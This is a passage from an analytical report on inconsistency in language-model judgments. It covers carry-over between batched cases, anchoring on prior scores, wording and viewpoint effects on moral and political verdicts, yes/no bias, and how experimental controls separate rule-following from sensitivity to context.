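Comparing each answer with the same model's answer to the same item alone is more informative, because it removes the effect of the item's quality. In the fixed order, the average difference was −0.015 and not statistically significant, although shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. When Temkit alternated items that deserved "yes" with items that deserved "no", the difference was −0.116 and clearly significant, but it did not grow along the sequence. Temkit recommends this mixed order to companies that can't give each item its own conversation.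 The mixed order prevents long runs of the same answer, but in this test it moved the models further from their independent judgments than the fixed order did.

Running the sorted list backwards would be a better test. The seven ambiguous items would stay in the middle but follow seven bad items instead of seven good ones. Any difference in how often the models approved the ambiguous items would have to come from the items before them.

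### Thirty proposals in shuffled batches

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch contained all 30 in a new random order, so position did not depend on quality. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that immediately followed an acceptance, a gap of −6.4 points (95% interval −8.9 to −3.9). The asylum decisions showed a gap in the same direction.

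Up to about 3.4 points of such a gap could arise even if earlier cases had no influence on later ones. Each proposal appears only once per batch, so after Gemini accepts a strong one, the remaining 29 are slightly weaker on average. Conversely, if a judge is lenient throughout one batch and strict throughout another, neighbouring decisions will tend to agree, which can hide a contrast effect.

Li and Ding therefore fitted a model that accounts for both. In its simplest form it is

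log-odds of acceptance = θ + βY + γF + u

where θ is the quality of the proposal and *u* is the judge's general leniency in that batch. *Y* is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 only for the first proposal. The coefficient β measures the *carry-over effect*, the influence of one case on the next, and γ measures the effect of coming first. For all three judges, β was negative and distinguishable from zero. An acceptance therefore made the next acceptance less likely even after allowing for the quality of the proposals.

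Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to the decisions two and three places back. Its β was about −1.06, so a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have about a 26% chance after an acceptance, other things being equal. When Li and Ding collected 100 new batches, 34 of 36 observed rates of moving from one decision to the next fell within the range the models had predicted.

These results show that decisions in a batch depend on each other, but they don't show why. A judge might reject a proposal because it looks weak beside the last one, or because the judge has already accepted too many. The second reason could make sense for a grant programme with a limited budget, but not for a refund desk where every customer who meets the deadline is entitled to a refund.

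### Earlier scores and answers

If a system asks for revisions until a text is good enough, each new judge may also see the previous judge's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 needed for acceptance. One version of the prompt gave no history. A second described the text as a revision, and a third also included an attempt number and a prior score that the researchers had picked at random from below 4.

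The third version lowered the average score for seven of the eight models by a statistically distinguishable amount compared with the version without a history. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Change in score | Change in acceptances (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |

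Some of this effect may not be anchoring. If it were, a prior score of 1 should lower judgments more than a prior score of 3.9. For one creative text that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without a history, 4.80 when the text was called a revision and 4.36 when a prior score was included, but the value of that prior score made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 may have been responding only to the sign that an earlier judge had turned the text down. For a summary, however, its scores rose with the prior score. The version with a prior score also included the attempt number, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score.

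A company that pays for a second judgment usually wants an independent one, although a judge has some reason to consider a prior score that appears genuine, as a second examiner might. Kapetanovic and colleagues show that losing this independence can leave more errors uncorrected. They tested GPT-4.1 on 222 commercial messages that an older model had classified wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of these errors when given only the message, and 11.3% when the prompt also included the wrong label.

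Telling the model to disregard the history had mixed results. On another 219 messages, adding a wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was present. In a test on the summary, the same kind of warning did not reduce the drop in score, and asking for step-by-step analysis made the drop larger.

A model's previous answer can have a similar influence. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 models pairs of questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, as either "yes" or "no", and measured how the second answer changed. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that word, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer.

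The direction of the effect varied with the model and the prompt. In Qwen3-0.6B, a "yes" to the first question made "yes" more likely for the second in every pair. In the larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, this happened in only 12% of pairs with a prompt to answer as a survey respondent, but in 81% with a prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant. A company therefore can't assume that a model that repeats its answers in one application will do so in another.

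Armstrong also found that the influence works through much the same internal process across subjects. Removing a single pattern from a model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model, but in some models it also changed answers to questions asked alone. The result does not directly apply to cases about separate customers, because answers about one subject often should depend on each other. For example, someone who says chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby.

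In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), one model gave more consistent answers when it was first asked what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment on people with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They described a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and said that one of them had performed surgery. The models then estimated the chance that this person was the doctor. The question about the share of doctors and nurses came before this task in half of the sessions and after it in the other half.

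Claude estimated the chance at 100% in all 210 sessions where the question came first, but its median estimate was 95% when the question came last. Both models nearly always answered that no nurses perform surgery, and if that is true, 100% is correct.

In a second study, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order of the questions affected the models' answers but not the human participants'. In the hospital study, order had affected both, with an effect of 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude on a scale that measures how consistently answers in one order exceed answers in the other. If a model's answers hardly vary, a shift of five points can produce a high score on this scale, so these figures don't show that the models' estimates moved further than people's.

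### Three requests in six orders

*Counterbalancing* means arranging the orders so that each case appears equally often in every position and equally often after every other case. Suppose the refund desk receives three requests. Request A, made on day 5, is a clear approval. Request B is a close call because the customer and the courier disagree about the delivery date. Request C, made on day 90, is a clear refusal. The three requests have six possible orders, and the invented results below are for 100 conversations in each order.

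| Order | Position of B | Request just before B | Approvals of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 1 | None | 51 |
| B, C, A | 1 | None | 49 |
| A, B, C | 2 | A | 36 |
| C, B, A | 2 | C | 52 |
| C, A, B | 3 | A | 33 |
| A, C, B | 3 | C | 47 |

To estimate the carry-over effect, compare B after A with B after C while keeping its position the same, then average the two differences:

½ [(36 − 52) + (33 − 47)] = −15 points

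To estimate the position effect, compare the average approval rate in third place with that in second place:

½ (33 + 47) − ½ (36 + 52) = −4 points

Each of these averages includes one order where B follows A and one where it follows C, so carry-over from the preceding request cancels out. Both estimates have a standard error of about 5 points. The desk therefore shows a contrast effect, but the data are compatible with no difference between second and third place.

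B was approved in 50% of conversations when it came first and 44% when it came second. This difference could come from B's position or from the mere presence of an earlier case. Putting a few factual questions before B, as Temkit did, would help to separate the two. When B comes third, both of the other requests come before it. If the influence of a case lasts for two turns, the third-place comparison measures the effect of the latest request minus the effect of the one before it.

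The orders need to balance which request comes immediately before each one, as well as each request's position. The three orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B put each request in every position once, but B never comes straight after C. B's approval rate averages 39% over these three orders and 45% over all six. Using all six orders still doesn't show whether A's facts or its approval caused the carry-over. To find out, the experimenter would have to write the desk's earlier replies, as Armstrong did, and show the same requests with opposite decisions.

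### Fresh contexts, random order and averages

The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each case. This removes carry-over completely and lets the cases run at the same time, but the model has to read the policy again for every case. With a 1,000-token policy and 30 requests of 300 tokens each, the model reads about 39,000 tokens in separate conversations, compared with about 10,000 if all the requests are in one prompt.

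| Method | Tokens the model reads | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each request | 39,000 | None |
| One batch in random order | 10,000 | Remains, but falls on requests at random |
| Average over six random orders | 60,000 | Partly averages out |
| Average over 30 counterbalanced orders | 300,000 | Balanced across requests |

Fresh contexts cost about four times as much as a single batch, but less than averaging over four orders. Sharing a conversation may not save anything if requests arrive one at a time, because the model has to reread the growing conversation at each turn. For the same 30 requests, that would add up to about 170,000 tokens, not counting the model's replies. Many providers charge less for text they have already processed, so the bill could be much lower.

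Randomizing the order takes little computation and prevents any group of customers from always coming after strong cases. It doesn't make an individual decision fairer, because a customer whose case is close may still lose a refund because of the case before it. Temkit suggests a compromise in which only uncertain cases get a fresh context. This could work well if the company can identify those cases with little extra computation, using the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". If it has to run each case several times to find out, it might as well use a fresh context for every case.

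Averaging over orders is more useful for measurement than for deciding individual requests. It estimates how a case fares in a typical queue, which may differ from how it fares alone. In the example, the desk approved B 45% of the time on average over six orders, but 50% of the time when B came first. Li and Ding show that simple averages over random orders usually identify the best item in a set if it is clearly better than the rest. A balanced set of orders called a Williams square can help slightly. For an even number of items, it needs only as many orders as there are items. In their simulations with six items, it raised the rate of correct choices by 1 to 3 percentage points for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5 and not at all for one modelled on Gemini.

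Comparing two groups of cases by their average approval rates can be misleading. Suppose both cases in one group have log-odds of approval of 1, while those in the other have −1 and 3. Both groups average 1, but their average approval rates are 73% and 61%. Li and Ding define quality in log-odds, so by their definition this 12-point gap is an error. In a simulation of two groups with equal average quality, a test based on approval rates gave false positives 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150, while a test based on their fitted model stayed close to the intended 5%. However, the gap is real for a company that wants to know how many refunds each group receives, so it should compare approval rates.

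A shared context is still reasonable when the task is comparative, such as choosing the five best proposals out of 30. When a stated rule lets each case pass or fail separately, the model doesn't need to see the other cases, so a fresh context for each one is usually worth the overhead. The company also has to keep earlier scores and labels out of the case file, because otherwise the model would see them even in a new conversation.

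## Wording and point of view in moral and political judgments

People also ask language models moral and political questions, such as whether they wronged a sister or whether a country should admit more refugees, and rarely give a rule for answering them. So far, this report has called a cue irrelevant because a rule gave it no weight. Without a rule, an experimenter who rewords a question and gets a different verdict has to argue separately that the rewording shouldn't have mattered. That is easy to argue for some changes, such as asking the same yes-or-no question the other way round, and much harder for others.

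### Everyday dilemmas retold

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models read each post and chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information.

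Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Viewpoint changes retold the story in the third person, about "the main person", or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. The remaining rewrites added a short remark that favoured one side, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all kept the core conflict. The table shows how often each kind of rewrite changed the verdict, and how often three runs on the unchanged post gave differing verdicts.

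| Model | Surface edit | Added remark | New viewpoint | Three runs, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The researchers conclude that surface edits had no more effect than sampling noise. But the last column overstates the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree than the two verdicts in a matched pair. If the runs vary between only two possible verdicts, a pair of runs disagrees two thirds as often as a set of three, or about 5.5% of the time on average. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect, particularly on GPT-4.1.

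The effect of viewpoint looks much larger, but the experiment also changed the answer labels. For the original posts, the models chose among the forum's own verdicts, such as "You're the Asshole". For the retold posts, they chose among labels such as "At_Fault". These are different judgments, since someone can be at fault for forgetting a birthday without being an asshole. The first-person version changed 21.3% of verdicts, but the published example of it does little more than replace "AITA" with "Am I at fault", so the new labels could easily explain many of those changes. The third-person version, which also used new labels, changed 27.3%. To isolate the effect of viewpoint, the researchers would have to use the same labels for every version.

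Even then, it might be reasonable to judge the third-person version differently. A first-person post is one side's account of a quarrel, and a sensible reader allows for what the narrator may have left out. The same events in neutral third-person prose read more like established facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their rewrites can subtly change how intentional an act seems, or how close the people in the story are.

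### Where the verdicts flip

As in the earlier experiments, verdicts flipped most often in close cases. The more a model's verdict on an unchanged post varied between runs, the more often rewrites tended to flip it. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the paper's abstract gives a higher range. The paper's statistical model predicts flip rates of 15% to 25% for posts with nearly constant verdicts and 35% to 55% for posts with much more varied ones, depending on the language model.

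Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped least often (8.9%), followed by those that blamed only the narrator (29.8%), everyone (50.6%) and no one (54.0%). The order is plausible, because a verdict that blames everyone or no one may reflect merit on both sides. But these rates don't fit the paper's overall flip rate of 12.4%. More than half of the original verdicts blamed only the other party, so the rates imply an overall rate of at least 18%.

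Changing one sentence in a post can change the models' verdicts. In one post, a man writes that his girlfriend, who often has severe anxiety after caffeine, asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and that he upset her by asking whether she was sure. Three of the four models blamed no one. Three blamed him when his closing question about whether he was in the wrong was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," which was supposed to help him. Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that others thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3.

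Neither remark changes what happened, but both are evidence of a sort. Friends may know something the post leaves out, and a man who is certain he did nothing wrong may be less willing to listen to his girlfriend. Whether that should affect a verdict about one cup of tea is a moral question.

### Changing how the model gives its verdict

The researchers also changed the instructions for 100 unedited posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that normally carries an operator's instructions, changed 22.5%, though the published prompts also differ slightly in wording. When the models received only the post, with no instructions or list of verdicts, 55.0% of verdicts changed.

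Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how a question is asked matters more than any change to the story, but that comparison isn't quite fair. The 100 posts included equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so they contained far more of the kinds that flip easily than the full collection did. Verdicts on those posts would also have flipped more often when nothing changed.

The 55.0% flip rate is also uncertain because another model sorted the free-form answers into the five verdicts. That model agreed with one human annotator on only 47.5% of a sample and with a second on 55.9%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 67.8%. Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether an answer blamed the narrator, so the shift in blame is more trustworthy than the flip rate. With instructions, 38.2% of verdicts blamed the narrator alone, compared with 9.2% without them. A person who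 pastes her story into a chat window may get a much kinder judgment than the same model would give in a test.

Extended thinking made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8% of the time without it and 69.2% of the time with it. Smaller changes of format can also affect answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that reversing the two options in each choice changed a model's ranking of moral principles in 26 of 30 sets.

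### Answering "no" to opposite questions

A changed judgment is hardest to defend when two questions are exact opposites. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A respondent contradicts themselves by answering "no" both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether the person should stay on the call instead of helping.

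Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger *omission bias* than people, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

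In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again, along with a bias towards answering "no". Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" even when the wording of the question reversed what "no" meant, while people did not. The researchers also found some evidence that both biases come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

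Researchers need to ask both versions of the question to separate the two biases. Suppose a model favours helping the roommate in 40% of runs when asked whether to leave the call, and in 70% when asked whether to stay. If the bias towards answering "no" is equally strong in both versions, the model's rate without that bias is the average, 55%, and the bias shifts the result by 15 points in each direction. A researcher who asked only the first question would see 40% and mistake part of the bias towards "no" for a reluctance to act.

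The bias towards answering "no" is plainly an inconsistency, because nobody has a moral reason to prefer that word. But the preference for inaction may reflect a moral view, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, even if the models apply this view more strongly than most people would.

Tests of other questions gave similar results. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for a tendency to agree and instead found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models tested were from an earlier generation.

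Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Each answer to a yes-or-no question combines a word, its position in the list of options and the verdict it stands for, and Huang varied these separately. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. In several of the newest models, flipping the question revealed almost no bias, but the fuller design found a bias in the verdict itself that swapping words and positions could not detect.

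Huang also had models state their decisions in free text, which a separate model then transcribed. Transcribers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored, a much higher rate than for the free-form Reddit verdicts. But the tasks differ, because Huang's models stated a decision, while the Reddit answers were often advice that only hinted at one. An operator who wants to avoid bias from the words "yes" and "no" could ask for a decision in a sentence and classify it afterwards.

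### Naming the author's nationality

Changing the stated source of a text does not change the text itself or the question asked about it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public-health topics. Some prompts named no author, while others attributed the statement to another language model or to a person of a given nationality. Each model assessed each statement ten times, for a total of 192,000 assessments.

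When the prompt named no author, the models agreed closely with one another. Attributing a statement to a Chinese person lowered every model's agreement with it, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a model from a Chinese company. A simple preference for the developer's own country therefore doesn't explain the bias.

An author's nationality is usually irrelevant to whether a statement is right. It can matter when the statement refers to the author's own country, as in "Our government handled the epidemic well", or when it is an eyewitness report, whose reliability depends on the witness. But these exceptions would justify a different judgment only for certain statements, and they would not systematically favour one nationality over another.

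In a University of Zurich press release, Spitale calls language models "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment supports a narrower recommendation to remove the author's name before a model evaluates a text. The models agreed with each other when no author was named, although they may still share a mistake.

### "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants"

Political vocabulary is harder to classify because opponents often use different words for the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each question had two versions that differed only in contested terms, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants". The models answered on a five-point scale or in open text, and three of the ten then scored all the open-text answers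 on the same scale.

The answers moved an average of 0.74 points towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Among the seven open-weight models, the shift was large enough to reverse a model's position in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open-text pairs. The rates for the three closed models were 7.3% and 1.2%. Of the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%.

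Sampling noise doesn't explain the main result, because noise has no political direction. The open-text reversal rate is less certain, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the scoring model. In a check of 200 answers, the combined scores were within one point of the human consensus 95.0% of the time, but fell on the same side of the issue only 80.5% of the time. A reversal means crossing from one side to the other, so these errors affect the measured rate, and the gap between open text and multiple choice may be smaller than it looks.

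Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms aren't always strictly equivalent. "Illegal" implies that a person's presence in the country is against the law, which "undocumented" does not, though both questions may concern the same people. Other pairs can differ in what they cover. A ban on "semi-automatic rifles" might include guns that a ban on "assault weapons" would leave out, so someone could consistently support one and oppose the other. The effect was largest for questions about Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01) and smallest for immigration (0.28). The terms used for Gaza and gun control may differ more in meaning, or the models may be more sensitive to them.

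A second treatment built a political claim into the question, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to economic growth. This shifted answers further, by 1.14 points on average, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistency because a person can believe both claims. In the multiple-choice version, agreeing with both would count as a shift, since the scoring treats agreement with each claim as support for its side.

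The third treatment avoids this problem by leaving the question unchanged and adding a short biography of the user. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. A model may have good reason to explain a policy differently to different people, but the user's politics don't affect how good the policy is.

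### Context that should change a verdict

A model whose moral verdicts never changed would be useless. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) give the example of a law-abiding person who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. Most people would at least understand the difference. The researchers therefore studied changes in context that moral psychologists have found to influence people, and did not assume that a changed verdict was a mistake.

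Each of the 302 dilemmas offers a choice between keeping a moral rule, such as "Do not kill", and breaking it to achieve something else. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that holds them. Each dilemma has up to three variations, which make the benefit of breaking the rule explicit ("to prevent greater loss of life"), describe the victims' suffering vividly ("terrified screams") or replace strangers with the decision-maker's family.

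In the original dilemmas, 19 of 22 models usually kept the rule. The variations made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured the rule at first shifted about as much as the others, so a model's answer to one version of a dilemma is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a changed one.

In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people also became more willing to break the rules, but for partly different reasons.

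| Variation | Shift in people's answers towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Family in place of strangers | +12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | +10.5 points |
| Explicit benefits | +8.3 points |

Most models, by contrast, responded most to explicit benefits. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its judgments when people changed theirs. The evidence for this is correlations over at most 20 dilemmas. With so few, any correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so the comparison between individual models is rough.

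The survey can't establish which changes ought to matter, because people have biases too, including the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues measured. Moral theories also disagree. Strict utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally, so they would value a hostage's life the same whoever she is related to. Others hold that parents owe their children more than they owe strangers. If a model changes its answer because the hostage is someone's child, that is an error on the first view but can be good judgment on the second.

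Vivid descriptions of suffering raise a similar problem. If the original dilemma already says that a gang is holding hostages, a sentence about their screams may add no new fact, and a critic could call it a sympathy cue. But it may also show how badly the gang is treating the hostages, which matters if the decision depends on how much suffering it would prevent. The dispute is over which parts of a dilemma belong to the relevant facts *x* and which to the other text *n*. Experimenters have to decide this before counting errors, and they may reasonably disagree.

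Sauter and Schirmer suggest that how sensitive a model should be to context depends on what it is for. A model used for legal work may need to keep strictly to its rules, while a personal assistant may need to give weight to its user's relationships. They also describe a way to make a model more or less sensitive to context by altering its internal activity as it answers, but the operator still has to decide which kinds of context should count.

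### One moral theory and contradictory answers

Stating the moral theory in advance should remove some of this disagreement. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small open models to reason within one of three theories. In deontology, whether an act is right depends on whether it follows moral rules, in utilitarianism on its consequences, and in virtue ethics on whether it fits a good character. The scenarios involved conflicts such as those between truthfulness and avoiding harmful consequences, or between fairness and efficiency.

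For each theory, a model answered three differently framed questions about the same scenario. With help from Gemini, the researchers translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language that can express what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. They then compared each pair of answers. For example, "it is obligatory to tell the truth" and "it is permissible to lie" contradict each other if they apply to the same situation.

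Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The 78% rate is from the worst setting rather than a typical one, and it may be imprecise because it is based on so few pairs. With three pairs per scenario for each model, seven contradictory pairs out of nine would give 78%.

Some contradictions may also come from the translation. "Tell the truth unless it would cause serious harm" is compatible with "you may lie to prevent serious harm", but the two conflict if the translation drops the conditions. The three questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so different answers may sometimes have been correct. Nonetheless, appealing to another moral theory can't justify a real contradiction, although it could justify an answer in the hostage dilemmas.

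A moral theory still leaves much more open than the fixed limits in Chun and Elkins's loan and triage cases, where models were almost perfectly consistent. A utilitarian must estimate the consequences of each action before comparing them. If a scenario specifies that a lie would spare a patient distress, but not whether he would later discover it, a model might assume in one answer that he never does and in the next that he soon will. It would then recommend lying in the first answer and honesty in the second, while applying the same theory both times. Adding the missing fact to the scenario would show whether the model had changed its principle or only its assumption about whether the patient finds out.

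## Experimental designs that separate rule-following from sensitivity to context

A model that doesn't react to a sad story may be following its rule, or it may be ignoring part of its input. An experiment's design determines how well we can distinguish the two. The table compares the main experiments in which a model had a criterion to apply. It leaves out the moral dilemmas because most of them had no criterion.

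| Experiment | Criterion | Cases | Matched control | Positive control | Several orders | People judged the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | Disputed point of law | One, close for judges | No neutral defendant | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Loans, triage and grades | Rules, one standard | Nine clear-cut, three doubtful | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No |
| JuryBench | Standard | Mostly close | No | No | Not needed | 25 of 500 cases |
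| τ-Emotion-Bench | Rules | Mixed | No published scores | No | Not needed | No |
| Exceptions to a policy | Rules | Small to large violations | Six graded versions | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Past refund decisions | Rules and discretion | Close calls | Yes | In side tests | Past cases shuffled | 40 of 65 requests |
| Research proposals in batches | Standard | Mixed | Same proposals reordered | No | 200 random orders | No |

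No experiment has every feature. The war crimes appeal has the best human comparison, but it uses only one case. The best controls are in the loan, triage and grade decisions, which had no human participants. Case order matters only when a model is given several cases in one conversation, so most of the experiments didn't need to vary it.

### What each control rules out

A matched control differs from the test version only in the cue. Chun and Elkins used neutral text of nearly the same length as the hardship story. Yao and colleagues had to control for the tool call that a search for past cases adds to the prompt along with the cases. They ran a search that returned nothing, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 53.6% of the requests, compared with 55.6% without a search. The search itself therefore probably had little effect, although the interval for the difference runs from −13.2 to +8.6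 points.

Even well-matched versions can become unequal if a model fails to answer one of them more often. In the loan, triage and grade decisions, Mistral-7B gave no valid answer to 24.6% of the neutral prompts and 17.8% of the prompts with a story. It was also the only one of the eight models whose drift, −2.6 points, had an interval that excluded zero. Chun and Elkins calculate that the uneven losses could have biased this figure by up to 5.8 points in either direction, so they treat it as only suggestive. Researchers should report invalid answers separately for each version, because the approval rate doesn't show whether a sad story makes a model fail to answer more often.

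A positive control is more demanding when researchers score matched pairs instead of single situations. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Certo, a small model that chooses an action by scoring each option on a list. They wrote pairs of situations in which changing one condition, such as whether a request came before or after a deadline, changed the correct action. One version of Certo chose correctly in 55% of the situations but got both situations right in only 30% of the pairs. A model that always chose the same action would get half the situations right but no complete pairs.

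After training on similar pairs, the model got both right 98.7% of the time. But on a set of real insurance, policy and contract questions, it answered 18 of 36 short questions correctly, no more than before the training. A positive control written from a template can therefore overstate how well a model will handle rules that people wrote for other purposes.

Repeated runs separate the effect of a cue from sampling noise and identify close calls, the requests a model approves in some runs and rejects in others. Researchers have to select the close calls on one set of runs and measure the cue's effect on another. Suppose a model approves each of many requests 10% of the time, and a researcher keeps those it approved in one, two or three of four runs. The kept requests have an average approval rate of 29% in those runs because the filter removed requests with no approvals. In fresh runs, the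 rate returns to 10%. If the researcher used the first runs as the control and the fresh ones to test a hardship story, the story would appear to lower the approval rate by 19 points even if it had no effect.

A close call for one model may be clear-cut for another. Yao and colleagues chose 65 requests on which DeepSeek's decisions were split, but GPT-5.6 Luna approved only 14 of them between 25% and 75% of the time. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, instead used human labels to identify ambiguous cases. They studied models that judge whether an AI agent acted safely. Human annotators had labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the researchers counted a record as ambiguous if the two labels differed. This method identifies cases where the strictness of the standard matters to people, but they may not be close calls for the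 model.

Varying two things at once in a factorial design shows whether each has an effect and whether one changes the effect of the other. Posner and Saran adopted such a design, in which the precedent and the defendant varied independently. Because GPT-4o responded to the precedent, its lack of response to the defendant is informative. Detecting an interaction takes much more data than detecting the effect of one factor. Yao and colleagues used 1,560 DeepSeek decisions to test whether recorded approvals and denials had a different effect alongside approvable facts than alongside deniable ones. The estimated difference was −6.4 points, but its interval ran from −39.9 to +26.9.

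The human comparisons also serve different purposes. In the war crimes appeal, judges and students read the same files as the model, so their verdicts show how the defendant affected each group. In the refund experiment, annotators judged each request without past cases shown alongside it. Their answers can be used to assess the model's decisions, but they don't show whether past cases would have influenced people too.

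### Changing only the rule

Each of these controls changes something about the case but keeps the rule the same. A model could pass them all without using the rule in its prompt if it had learned from training how such cases usually end. Changing the rule while keeping the case identical would better test whether the model uses the rule.

The simplest version tests the same letter, word for word, under two policies. A customer asks for a refund on day 34 and writes that her father has died. One policy extends the shop's 30-day deadline to 60 days for customers who have had a death in the family. Under the other, personal circumstances don't affect the deadline. A refund desk that follows the rule approves the request under the first policy and refuses it under the second, so it takes the death into account only when the policy makes it relevant.

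*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) explains a flaw in tests like the simple version. One policy is more generous than the other, so a model could get both answers right by approving under generous policies and refusing under strict ones, without connecting the policy to the letter. Adding a second letter and making the two policies equally generous fixes this. Suppose the second customer was travelling abroad when the deadline passed. One policy extends the deadline only for bereaved customers, and the other only for customers who were travelling. The counts below are invented, with 20 runs in each cell.

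| How the desk decides | Bereavement policy, bereaved customer | Bereavement policy, traveller | Travel policy, bereaved customer | Travel policy, traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Follows the rule but is swayed by grief | 20 | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| Approves every bereaved customer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Ignores everything personal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The desk in the bottom row would pass any test in which hardship never counts, but it fails this one because it refuses two customers whom the policies entitle to a refund. The second desk makes mistakes only in the third column, where the rule favours a much more mundane story over the sad one.

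The rest of the prompt has to stay the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, models judged the same conduct more leniently when other rules surrounded the relevant one, so adding a long clause to only one policy could affect the result. The shop should also accept both explanations as true in both versions, because doubt about the death would be a reason to refuse. Each policy needs several wordings. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, the share of verdicts that changed was up to 9.1 percentage points higher than in identical reruns.

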